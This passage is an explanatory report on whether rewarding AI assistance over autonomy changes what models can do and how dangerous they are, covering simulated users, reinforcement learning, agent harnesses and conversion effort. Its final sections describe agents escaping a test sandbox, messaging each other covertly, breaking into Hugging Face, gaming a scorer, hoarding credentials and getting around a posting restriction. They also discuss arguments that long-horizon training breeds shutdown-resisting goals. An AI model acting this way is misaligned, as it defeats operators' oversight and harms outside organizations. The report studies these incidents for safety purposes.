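Wu and colleagues also ran a study with 201 people, who each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people took 10.4% less time than with the original model. One participant liked that it made them "think of things you never thought of", while another complained about having to repeat information. But the participants rated their own documents and nobody wrote without AI, so the study measured how people felt about the help and how quickly they worked, not uplift.

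### Simulated users and real ones

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the realism of the simulated user matters. The researchers trained copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, varying only the simulated user. Two language models, given the user's goal, scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the score was the reward.

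One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person, as in CollabLLM. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. In a study with 283 participants, people preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the original assistant in 50.6% of comparisons (±4.2 points), which is no detectable gain. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned model to the original in 58.1%.

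The assistant trained with the role-player improved only at satisfying the role-player. Its ratings dropped sharply when Suh and colleagues paired it with the fine-tuned user. This is like "test practice" in the incentive model, where effort raises the measured assistive score without helping anyone. Suh and colleagues attribute the drop to the role-player's predictability, because an assistant trained only with orderly users doesn't learn to handle people who rephrase things confusingly or skip steps.

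More realistic role-playing helped somewhat. On WildBench, a test built from real conversations, the original model met 51.1% of the items on a checklist for good replies. Training with the basic role-player raised this to 53.6%, and starting the role-player from real opening messages raised it to 56.6%. Adding personality instructions, such as being impatient, gave 57.7%. Training with the fine-tuned user gave 61.5%. Using a larger model brought a clear gain for the fine-tuned user but not for the role-player.

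Oddly, then, real people liked CollabLLM even though it was trained with a role-player. Its reward may have been better because it included the quality of the finished solution. People may also have liked it because it was a small model that had learned from a larger one, GPT-4o, which wrote the assistant's side of the example conversations.

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different way to make simulated users realistic. Earlier methods mostly train the simulator to reproduce what a particular user wrote next. But a user who wrote "too long" could also have written "shorter please", and an exact comparison penalizes the simulator for writing the second message. Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead have a language model judge how hard it is to tell the simulated message from the real one, given that user's earlier messages. Realism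 is still only a proxy for usefulness, and Suh and colleagues argue that a simulated user should be judged by how well an assistant trained with it does with real people.

#### Better conversation, the same problem-solving

In the study by Suh and colleagues, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat the one trained with the basic role-player by 12.9 points on creative writing and 10.2 on editing, but the two did not differ significantly on math and coding. The first assistant also gave clearer and more specific replies than the original model, but its numerical accuracy and code correctness did not change significantly. Suh and colleagues conclude that the training had "little effect on its underlying problem-solving capability".

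This is encouraging for advocates of metric reform who want better assistants. The incentive model's off-diagonal entry between assistance and problem-solving looks small here, so a developer could improve one without much improving the other. The result is less encouraging for people who worry about powerful agents and want a model that is less able to work alone, because problem-solving didn't fall. The model would be worse at problem-solving only compared with one whose developer had spent the same effort on that skill.

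Both conclusions are tentative. WildBench tests a single reply in a conversation, so it doesn't measure whether a model can complete a long task by itself, and a model with 3 billion weights would fail most such tasks both before and after training. The training also rewarded the general quality of the conversation, as scored by the judges. Rewarding working code at the end of the conversation might well have improved the code.

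### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model already produces at least occasionally. Some researchers infer that it mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, while others think it can build new ones. If it only brings out abilities from initial training, rewarding assistance instead of autonomy may do less than advocates of metric reform hope.

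*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning on math, programming and visual reasoning with their base models, the same models before that training. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it at least once in k attempts.

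An invented set of 100 problems shows how the number of attempts can reverse a comparison:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt on 60 easier problems | 30% | 80% |
| Chance per attempt on 20 harder problems | 2% | 0% |
| Chance per attempt on 20 hardest problems | 0% | 0% |
| pass@1 | 18.4% | 48% |
| pass@200 | 79.6% | 60% |

The trained model does far better than the base model with one attempt per problem, but worse with 200. Given that many attempts, the base model almost always finds a solution to the harder problems by chance, whereas the trained model no longer uses the right approach to them.

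Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better than the base models with few attempts but worse with many. The base models already produced the trained models' lines of reasoning sometimes. They conclude that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's output, can add new patterns of reasoning.

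One difficulty is that a model can get the right answer by guessing. If every answer is a whole number below 1,000, then 1,000 random guesses will include the right one 63% of the time, even if the guesser can't do any math. Luck is a weaker explanation for success in programming, where a solution has to pass tests.

It is also debatable whether a success in one attempt out of 200 counts as an ability. When a computer can check the answers, the user can run all 200 attempts and keep the one that works. With legal advice, somebody would have to recognize the good answer. Reliability matters even more in long tasks. In the earlier example of a 50-step task, a model that got each step right 98% of the time finished in 36% of attempts. If its rate before training was 80%, it would have finished about once in 70,000 attempts, so training would have made it useful as an agent even though it could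 already do each step.

In reply to the skeptics, the 2025 ProRL project trained models for longer, on the view that ordinary runs may stop before new abilities appear. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues' conclusion, at least for training with a curriculum, which presents problems in a planned order. The order could plausibly matter because a model that never solves a problem earns no reward for it and so learns nothing from it. Training on easier problems first may get the model to the point where it sometimes solves the hard one.

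If Yue and colleagues are right, critics of metric reform have a stronger case. Rewarding assistance would leave a model's autonomous abilities in its weights, where someone else could bring them out. Skills such as asking good questions would also mostly be present before that training, which is consistent with how much CollabLLM's base model improved when given an instruction. Metrics could then change capabilities mainly by influencing initial training or by leading developers to distill from different models.

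If long reinforcement learning does build new abilities, a model that spent the whole run in conversations would lack some abilities it could have gained by working alone. Metric reform could then change what models can do, making them worse at autonomous work and better at assistance. But distillation could gradually undo this effect, because a company could train its assistant on the output of another company's agent.

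The two views differ less in practice than they seem to. If bringing out a latent ability takes months of expensive training, the model effectively lacks that ability for someone who wants to use it next week.

### A model built for collaboration

The studies by Wu, Suh and their colleagues adjusted finished models, while Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, trained one from scratch to work with people in real time. The company's *Interaction Models* argues that a harness can only imitate interaction and that "it must be part of the model itself", which contradicts the view that assistance is packaging.

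An ordinary chatbot waits for the user to finish and takes in nothing new while it replies. The company's model, TML-Interaction-Small, alternates between processing 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text and producing 200 milliseconds of output. It can therefore interrupt a speaker who makes a mistake, translate while someone talks, or count push-ups aloud. Other systems respond only when a separate program detects that the user has stopped talking, so they may agree to count push-ups and then stay silent because nobody speaks again.

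The company reports that its model averaged 77.8 on FD-bench v1.5, which tests how models handle interruptions and background speech. The best competitor scored 54.3. On a test of following instructions in spoken conversation, the model scored 43.4. This was higher than rivals that answer immediately, but lower than OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0, which scored 48.5 when reasoning at length. The company also devised or adapted tests of timing and visual attention, and reports that no existing model can meaningfully perform them.

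These abilities are more likely to be new capabilities than anything in CollabLLM, because a new interface around the same weights wouldn't let a chatbot listen while it speaks. But the company tested its own model and did not fine-tune rival models to see how far they would catch up. Its scores also measure timing, perception and accuracy, not whether anyone's work improved.

The company describes agentic intelligence as essential and intends to develop it further, so it does not present collaboration as a substitute for autonomy. A second model in its system handles long reasoning and tool use in the background. Real-time perception would also be useful to a robot working alone.

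The post gives one reason to think that current training neglects assistance. It quotes another developer's documentation, according to which a frontier model's benefits were less clear when people worked with it interactively. Some found it too slow, and letting it run autonomously for a long time brought out more of its coding ability. But this could be due to the model's speed and interface rather than anything it had failed to learn.

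### Two training runs from one model

A cleaner experiment would start with two copies of one base model and give each the same amount of post-training. Researchers would reward one copy for finishing tasks alone and the other for how much it improved a partner's result on the same tasks. They would then score both copies on working alone and on helping a partner.

The first scores would reflect both what each copy can do and what it tends to do, so the researchers would also need to prompt and lightly fine-tune each copy for the work it hadn't trained on. Suppose the autonomy-trained copy scores 60 on solo tasks and the assistance-trained copy scores 40. After a few hundred examples of solo work, the assistance-trained copy might reach 58. Its original training would then have changed mostly its habits, as critics of metric reform expect. If it reached only 45, the two training runs would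 have produced models with different capabilities. Repeating the test on the autonomy-trained copy, with assistance tasks, would show whether it could easily learn to assist.

The partner would have to know something the model doesn't, such as a client's preferences. Otherwise the partner could hand over the whole task, and both copies would receive much the same training. The final assistive scores should come from real people, because role-players badly misled the assistants in the study by Suh and colleagues. The base model would need to be strong enough to complete some long tasks, because researchers would learn nothing if both copies scored near zero. They would also have to repeat each run, since two copies trained with identical rewards can turn out differently by chance.

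"Equally expensive" also needs a definition. Simulating several continuations of a conversation takes far more computation than checking one finished answer, so the assistant would practice on fewer tasks for the same money. Equal spending is the better comparison for predicting what developers would do, but training on equal numbers of tasks would show more about how the abilities are related.

Wu, Suh and their colleagues did not run this comparison, and neither did Thinking Machines Lab, but Wu and colleagues came close. In a side experiment on writing documents, they trained some versions of their model on how the rest of the conversation would go, and another only on the quality of its next reply, which resembles a reward for working alone. The first group wrote better documents with the simulated user and needed fewer tokens. However, Wu and colleagues scored every version only in conversation.

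## How much work does it take to turn an assistant into an agent?

Without a paired experiment of that kind, the best evidence on conversion effort comes from people who tried to make an existing model act alone. Conversion effort is the data, compute and skill needed to bring a model trained to assist up to the autonomous performance of one trained to act alone. Writing a harness takes the least effort, putting worked examples in the prompt takes more, and training the weights further usually takes the most. But few of these attempts began with a pure assistant, and recent models have often had a good deal of agent training before anyone tries to convert them.

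### Loops around GPT-4

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, describe the cycle that a simple harness runs:

1. The harness sends the model a goal, a list of possible actions, and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and names an action, such as a command to run.
3. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the record.
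4. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or gets stuck.

This is roughly the loop that Tallinn had called trivial. AutoGPT, an open-source program from 2023, ran such a loop around OpenAI's GPT-4 and let the model choose its own tools. *GAIA* (Mialon et al., 2023) tested AutoGPT on questions that are simple but tedious for people, such as finding a clinical trial's enrollment figure on a government website. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 answered 15% correctly when a person picked its tools for each question.

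Mialon and colleagues call AutoGPT's results "disappointing" even on the easiest questions, which take at most about five steps. A table in *Eliza* (2025), which presents a rival agent system, shows AutoGPT ahead on those questions, with 15.1% against 9.7% for GPT-4 without a loop. But on questions of about five to ten steps, AutoGPT scored 0.6% and GPT-4 alone scored 1.9%, and neither solved any of the hardest questions. Mialon and colleagues thought a person working with GPT-4 and its tools gave the best score for the time spent.

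Some early loops worked. In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023), Yang, Yue and He found that an agent of this type with GPT-4 beat models that other researchers had trained specifically for the same tasks by imitating examples. So a loop could already make GPT-4 a decent agent on some tasks without changing its weights.

AutoGPT's poor results were partly the fault of AutoGPT. METR (2024) ran several harnesses on 195 tasks, including repairing servers and answering questions from GAIA, and AutoGPT did noticeably worse than a very simple loop around the same model. METR also separated the effect of the harness from that of training:

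| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Simple loop, GPT-4 before post-training | 5% |
| Simple loop, GPT-4 as of June 2023 | 30% |
| METR's best harness, same June 2023 model | 38% |

The best harness had more tools and better prompts. At each step the model proposed eight actions, and a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one. Together, these changes added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training added about 25 points, but that figure is probably too high because METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model.

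OpenAI was selling GPT-4 mainly as a chat assistant at the time. If it also designed the post-training mostly for chat, that training taught the model much of what it needed to work in the loop, such as following instructions and keeping to a format. That would support the critics of metric reform. But the June 2023 model could also call tools in a set format, so some of its training was specifically useful for agents.

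Later models did much better with fairly ordinary harnesses. On a public subset of GAIA, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% in one harness and 49.7% in another. Because the two scores are so close, most of the improvement since AutoGPT probably came from the model.

### Why good advice can fail in a loop

Early agents often knew what to do next but still failed to finish the task. Kinniment and colleagues found that agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude proposed plausible plans and carried out many individual steps, but finished only the easiest of 12 tasks. In one test, an agent had to write a phishing email to a student who had agreed to take part. It researched someone else with the same name and used what it found in the email. A person checking each step would probably have caught the mistake at once. Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System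 Card* (2024) reports that on tasks such as setting up an open model on a rented server, GPT-4o completed some of the steps but none of the tasks in 100 trials.

The earlier example of a 50-step task showed how quickly small errors accumulate. More generally, suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and the model or a person corrects a share c of them. If one uncorrected error ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is

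(1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ

For a 50-step task, this gives:

| | 98% right per step | 99.5% right per step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody corrects errors | 36% | 78% | 41 points |
| The model corrects half of its own errors | 61% | 88% | 28 points |
| A person corrects nine errors in ten | 90% | 98% | 7 points |

These models would differ by 1.5 points as advisers on single steps, and they would still look similar on the whole task when working with a careful person. The gap becomes large only when they work alone, where one completes more than twice as many tasks as the other. A developer would therefore have little reason to raise a model from 98% to 99.5% under an assistive metric, but a strong reason under an autonomous one. This is probably the most plausible way for assistive metrics to leave a model less capable of working alone, and it could happen even if both models know the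 same things.

Longer tasks require a model to be more reliable at each step, though the difference can be too small to notice in a conversation. To finish half its attempts without any corrections, a model needs to get 98.6% of steps right in a 50-step task and 99.93% in a 1,000-step task.

Real errors are not independent, however. A model that misunderstands the goal may get every later step wrong, while a failed test can alert it to a mistake that it then fixes. In the table, a model that gets 98% of steps right and corrects three-quarters of its errors would do as well as one that gets 99.5% right and corrects none.

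A model trained only in conversation may not have learned to recover from errors, because the user usually points out what went wrong. It may also face situations that were not in its training, such as a half-finished program full of its own mistakes. Gwern's argument that systems learn from the consequences of their actions is more persuasive here than for the quality of advice.

A harness can supply some of the error recovery that a model lacks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared a plain loop with two harnesses that make the model plan first. In one of them, the model also acts as a reviewer that can ask for revisions. On the harder questions, agents in the planning harnesses recovered from errors partway through more often than agents in the plain loop.

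### The harness that suited GPT-6 Astra

A loop like AutoGPT's can add little, but a harness can make a large difference, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules by playing. Its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own method of managing the model's context (the text available to it).

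Those two results come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At equal settings, the gap is just as striking:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The second harness was also cheaper. At maximum effort, the test cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

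The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The other harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness that OpenAI tested discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model lost its plans and had to interpret the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, so the model gradually lost evidence from earlier in the game.

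Yet the same two settings raised the score of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only from 13.3% to 38.3%. The results aren't strictly comparable, because that test used the public games and Astra's used hidden ones. Even so, good context management evidently doesn't make every model an excellent player.

OpenAI also says that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and with summaries of long conversations. The second harness therefore restored the conditions that Astra had learned to work in. A model trained only as an assistant might gain much less, because it would have had little practice writing a summary and then resuming hours of work from it. Or it might gain nearly as much, if a general ability to write and reason is enough to keep useful notes. ARC Prize's comparison can't distinguish these possibilities because it includes no such model.

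#### Can outsiders build such a harness?

Customers without access to a model's weights can apparently build very effective harnesses. NVIDIA claims that its harness raised the ARC-AGI-3 score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. Strands Agents, whose harness is open source, claims 99.95% with the same model and basic tools for running commands and handling files. Both are advertising their own software, and a harness designed for one benchmark may not help on other tasks.

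On other work, elaborate harnesses added little. METR (2026) compared its own general harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their models. It measured how long a task the agents could complete with each harness, then repeatedly resampled the results to see how often one harness beat another. Claude Code beat a simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's more complicated harness in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

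METR noticed that GPT-5 ended many runs in Codex by addressing a user who wasn't there, with offers such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." It may have picked up this habit from working with people. METR thinks that extra instructions, such as not to give up early, could moderately improve results in both products. Habits like this are propensities, and they are among the easier things to change.

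Harness effects were larger in Starace's experiment, where changing the harness moved Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions by as much as 28 points. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14. Some of the gap may also come from the tools, because the plain loop had a web browser while the planning harnesses had a search tool. Starace had predicted that the more capable models would depend less on their harness, but the data didn't support this.

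These results are easier to reconcile if a bad harness can severely limit a model while an adequate one lets it do most of what it can. METR's simple loop was adequate for its tasks, whereas ARC Prize's standard harness made Astra forget. The work of conversion would then be finding a harness that suits the model, which can take some searching. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that moving from one GAIA harness to another improved some models and made others worse. Starace reports that METR once spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models, an amount of work that a small company could manage.

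### Examples in the prompt

An engineer with a working loop can also show the model how similar tasks went. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents send emails, make payments and shop in simulated apps. Automatic tests check that the agent made the right changes and no others.

The examples came from GPT-4o's own attempts at 147 practice tasks. A checker identified the successful attempts, and the program used these as examples when GPT-4o retried the tasks it had failed. The program eventually collected full records of success on 141 tasks. For each new task, the program retrieved the records of similar tasks and put them in the prompt.

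| Agent | Ordinary tasks solved | Harder tasks with unfamiliar apps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no example | 35.1% | not given |
| GPT-4o, one handwritten example | 50.6% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4o, two retrieved examples | 65.8% | 38.7% |
| Best trained agent | 71.3% | 45.7% |

On ordinary tasks, the prompted agent beat ten of the eleven trained agents in the comparison. The examples also made it more dependable, raising the share of tasks it solved in repeated runs from 22.0% to 61.3%. It took about half as many steps with them, which left fewer opportunities for error.

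GPT-4o's weights never changed, so it had the capability all along, which favors the critics. But all the trained agents used a different model, Qwen-2.5-32B, which has 32 billion weights. The result therefore shows that prompting one model can rival training another, but it doesn't show that examples can replace training for the same model. The best of the trained agents also had a larger lead on the unfamiliar apps, where the retrieved examples were less relevant.

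The method requires practice tasks with an automatic checker. AppWorld provides these, but a company that wants an agent to negotiate with suppliers would have to judge the practice runs itself. The method also adds to the cost of every task the agent does. According to Gupta and colleagues, each additional full example adds about 100,000 tokens per task. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, two examples would add 20 cents per task, or $20,000 over 100,000 tasks. At that volume, training might be cheaper. Gupta and colleagues found that short excerpts, newly chosen at each step, cost very little and generally helped, though less than full examples.

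### Seventy-eight demonstrations

Further training can seem to take very little work. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the open model GLM-4.5 on just 78 demonstrations. The model's score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long programming and research tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%.

Four doctoral students produced the demonstrations by working with OpenAI's GPT-5 on real programming and research problems, trying each one until they succeeded. The records include the model's reasoning, its tool use, the results and the students' comments. They average 42,400 tokens, so the whole set is about 3.3 million. Haupt and colleagues quote $2.40 per million tokens for fine-tuning. Even at ten times that price, one pass through the set would cost about $80, far less than the students' time and GPT-5's skill were worth.

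GLM-4.5 was already more than an assistant before it was tuned on the 78 demonstrations. Xiao and colleagues describe it as a model for reasoning, coding and agentic tasks, with a 90.6% success rate in calling tools, and it had the highest score of the untuned models they tested. The demonstrations may therefore have refined skills that its developer had already trained. The result is weak evidence of how many demonstrations it would take to convert a model trained only for conversation.

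Other details limit the result. The model used the same command-line tool in the demonstrations and in the test. Xiao and colleagues print a sample request for a web version of the board game Gomoku with increasingly strong computer opponents. This request closely matches one of the ten test tasks. If it was among the 78 used in training, the model had practiced a task very similar to one in the test. The average of seven other coding and tool-use scores rose only from 42.1% to 45.6% with the command-line tool, and from 48.7% to about 50% without it.

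The test wasn't entirely autonomous either, since AgencyBench allows up to three rounds of interaction. The demonstrations were also records of people collaborating with a model, and training on them appears to have made another model a better agent. This makes it harder to separate training for assistance from training for autonomy.

#### Agent training on a larger scale

More data did not reliably help. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5 on other collections of agent demonstrations and gave it the same test:

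| Training data | AgencyBench score |
|---|---|
| None beyond GLM-4.5's original training | 45.1% |
| 260 general agent demonstrations | 29.2% |
| 7,610 web demonstrations | 36.7% |
| 10,000 coding demonstrations | 47.8% |
| LIMI's 78 demonstrations | 73.5% |

Two of the larger collections made the model worse at this test. Someone attempting a conversion should therefore plan for failed attempts too, unless they already know which data will work. The 78 demonstrations also didn't make up for a weaker starting model. They raised the score of GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller version of GLM-4.5, from 17.0% to 34.3%, which was still below GLM-4.5's score without extra training.

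Most of the work in turning a pure assistant into an agent is probably the agent training that GLM-4.5 had already received. Developers tend to describe this training without saying how much they do. OpenAI says that it trains its models to reason before using tools and to keep that reasoning as they work, but it doesn't give the number of tasks or the amount of computation. Xiao and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion weights, optimized it for agent work and rewarded it for results that a computer could verify. It scored 24.1% on AgencyBench, so even a large model with such training can do badly with unfamiliar tools.

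Gundlach and colleagues speculate that a company like Anthropic benefits from training its model inside its own harness while adjusting the harness to suit the model. If they are right, an agent's quality depends partly on the fit between the two, which someone who copies only the harness or only the weights would not get. Neither this speculation nor LIMI settles whether the original training adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable, but converting an assistant requires that training in either case.

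### Who can pay?

The cost falls on different people depending on what they have access to.

| Method | Customer using the model through an interface | Holder of open weights | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a harness | Yes | Yes | Yes, and can train the model to fit it |
| Put examples in the prompt | Yes, but pays for longer prompts | Yes, but needs more computation for each task | Yes |
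| Fine-tune on demonstrations | Only if the developer offers it | Yes, with suitable hardware | Yes |
| Run large-scale agent training | No | Only with a large budget | Yes |

Customers can make a model a better agent without access to its weights. Gupta and colleagues nearly doubled GPT-4o's score on AppWorld, and needed nothing from its developer except continued paid access. But customers still depend on what the interface allows. OpenAI lets them switch on retained reasoning and compaction, but keeps the reasoning itself hidden. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only by giving it examples, and thought that full access to the weights might have produced substantially better results. A developer that doesn't want customers to build agents could withdraw such features, or detect and block long automated sessions.

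Once a developer has released the weights, it can no longer do this. Anyone with the hardware can fine-tune the model, and can use a stronger agent to produce the demonstrations, as the LIMI team did with GPT-5. Hardware is an obstacle for the largest models. At two bytes per weight, GLM-4.5's 355 billion weights take up 710 gigabytes before training starts. Many more people have the hardware to train smaller models. For example, researchers ran reinforcement learning on an open model with 32 billion weights to produce the trained agents that Gupta and colleagues used for comparison.

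An assistant's developer can turn it into an agent with less work than anyone else, because it already has the original training data, the computing power and the staff, and it can change the model and the harness together. If it kept an assistant and an agent as separate products, it could also train the assistant on the agent's records. For a developer that already builds agents, selling an assistant that works poorly on its own would be a product decision that it could reverse in its next round of post-training.

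## Would rewarding assistance make AI less dangerous?

A change that a developer could undo in its next training run might still prevent harm while it lasted. How much would depend on how the harm happens. A model can act against the people who run it, for instance by breaking out of a test environment. People can misuse a model to hurt others. They can also trust a model's mistakes, or stop checking its work because it is usually right.

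Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, draw similar lines. They keep misuse apart from "active" loss of control, in which a system gets around human oversight, and "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can't oversee them in practice. Metric reform could affect each kind of harm differently, depending on what it changed:

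| | Less autonomous capability | A habit of asking and stopping | Narrower packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model acts against its operators | Helps, because long plans fail | Helps while the habit holds | Helps wherever someone applies it |
| A person misuses the model | Helps only if the misuse needs an agent | Does little, because the misuser answers the questions | Helps unless the misuser holds the weights |
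| A person relies on it wrongly | Could help or hurt | Helps if the model points out its doubts | Helps if the work becomes easier to check |

### The protection that packaging gives

An assistant product can limit the model's access, ask the user before important actions, and deliver work in pieces small enough to check. A model without access to a company's payment system can't empty the company's accounts, however capable it is. If safeguards like these prevented most harm, metric reform could make AI safer just by making such products more popular.

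The incidents of 2026 are a good test of this idea. In July, OpenAI was running several models on very hard hacking problems in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents escaped, communicated through unauthorized channels, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly looking for answers to the test. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own report: the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

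Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two of them from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unsanctioned message board, and agents spent days trying to trick the test's scorer. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports a similar disclosure about misconfigured tests at Anthropic.

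Afterwards, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure while working on the same hacking problems. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran in ChatGPT's harness with ChatGPT's system prompt. The weights were the same, so this is strong evidence that packaging can protect people. OpenAI also says its software for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it had used hindsight to improve the monitor's ability to spot such behavior. Both claims come from a company with an interest in reassuring its customers, but even a tenfold reduction in the rate would be large.

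#### When nobody applies it

None of these protections was in place when the agents broke out. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have. Any developer that measures capability properly has to do something similar, because safeguards hide some of what a model can do. Product packaging therefore doesn't limit what a company does internally, where the newest models spend their first months, or what anyone can do by downloading open weights and writing their own harness.

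People can also ignore warnings from safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were leaving their test environments. One internal team had seen unauthorized internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related problem in July did not know how significant it was.

Approval steps can fail even when people use them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained for very long tasks. Someone told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on GitHub. The model spent an hour getting around the restrictions, then published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step. OpenAI concluded that checking single actions is no longer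 enough, because each action can look acceptable even when the sequence produces a result the user would never have approved.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. The monitor is still packaging, but it differs from the approval button of an ordinary assistant. An assistive metric wouldn't necessarily encourage either one. Some proposed versions deduct points for each minute of human time, so every interruption would lower the score.

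Weaker hacking skills would also have prevented the break-in, but a useful security assistant needs most of the skills the agents used. The agents' persistence stands out in OpenAI's account. The 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now rewards its models in training for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification, or stopping safely.

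Advocates of metric reform want to encourage these habits, but OpenAI started rewarding them without an assistive metric. An autonomous benchmark could also reward them by including some impossible tasks and giving full marks to an agent that says so.

### Does working alone for a long time make a model want things?

There may be a deeper reason to reward long unsupervised tasks less. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks that being able to finish such tasks is more or less the same thing as tending to act as if one wanted something. His essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* starts by observing that long plans keep going wrong. A system that succeeds anyway has to notice each obstacle, get past it, and return to the same target. People might begin to talk about a blender's goals, for example, if it crawled to the pantry,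 filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and makes no claim about what happens inside the system.

Soares adds that an AI may not pursue the target its developers trained it for. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans ended up wanting good meals and friends who admire them, and later invented birth control. An AI trained on long tasks could similarly end up pursuing things that were only correlated with success in training. If its developers then tried to shut it down, they would be another obstacle to those goals, and the AI would be very good at dealing with obstacles.

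If Soares is right, autonomous metrics directly reward a dangerous trait, and developers can't remove the trait while keeping the ability. A later review posted under the essay accepts the connection but lists three ways to avoid the danger. An AI might also have a stronger desire to be honest and helpful. Its developers might design its goals so that turning on people never appealed to it. Or people could keep humans involved in long tasks instead of building AIs that complete them alone. Reforming metrics is a mild version of the last option.

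However, Soares's definition also covers an ordinary assistant run in a loop, since the whole system keeps returning to its target. Training the model for assistance would then do little to prevent "wanting", because whoever wrote the loop supplied the goal. That person could presumably also switch the loop off, which makes this kind of wanting less worrying than a goal that training put into the weights.

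#### Evidence that it does

OpenAI's two reports from 2026 fit the argument well. The model trained for long tasks often kept trying where earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user. In a training run that contributed to the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that agents increasingly tried to probe the surrounding systems and sent each other unauthorized messages. The training then reinforced the probing. Some agents also stopped working on their own problems and began collecting access and credentials for the group, which is close to what theorists of power-seeking AI have long predicted.

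But OpenAI had no copy of the model with the same amount of training on short or supervised tasks, so something else could have caused the rise, such as flawed tests that rewarded cheating. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations into whether such misbehavior came from particular reinforcement learning runs. The agents also persisted partly by mistake. Many already had an answer that would have counted, but they had read a public description of the scorer and believed they needed more. They were trying to get a score, and some agents refused to take part at all.

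*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more knowledge tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation across 21 models was −0.44, which is only just distinguishable from chance. The study measured knowledge with exam questions, not long tasks, so if the correlation is real, it is a reason to worry about capable assistants as much as about agents.

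#### Evidence that it doesn't

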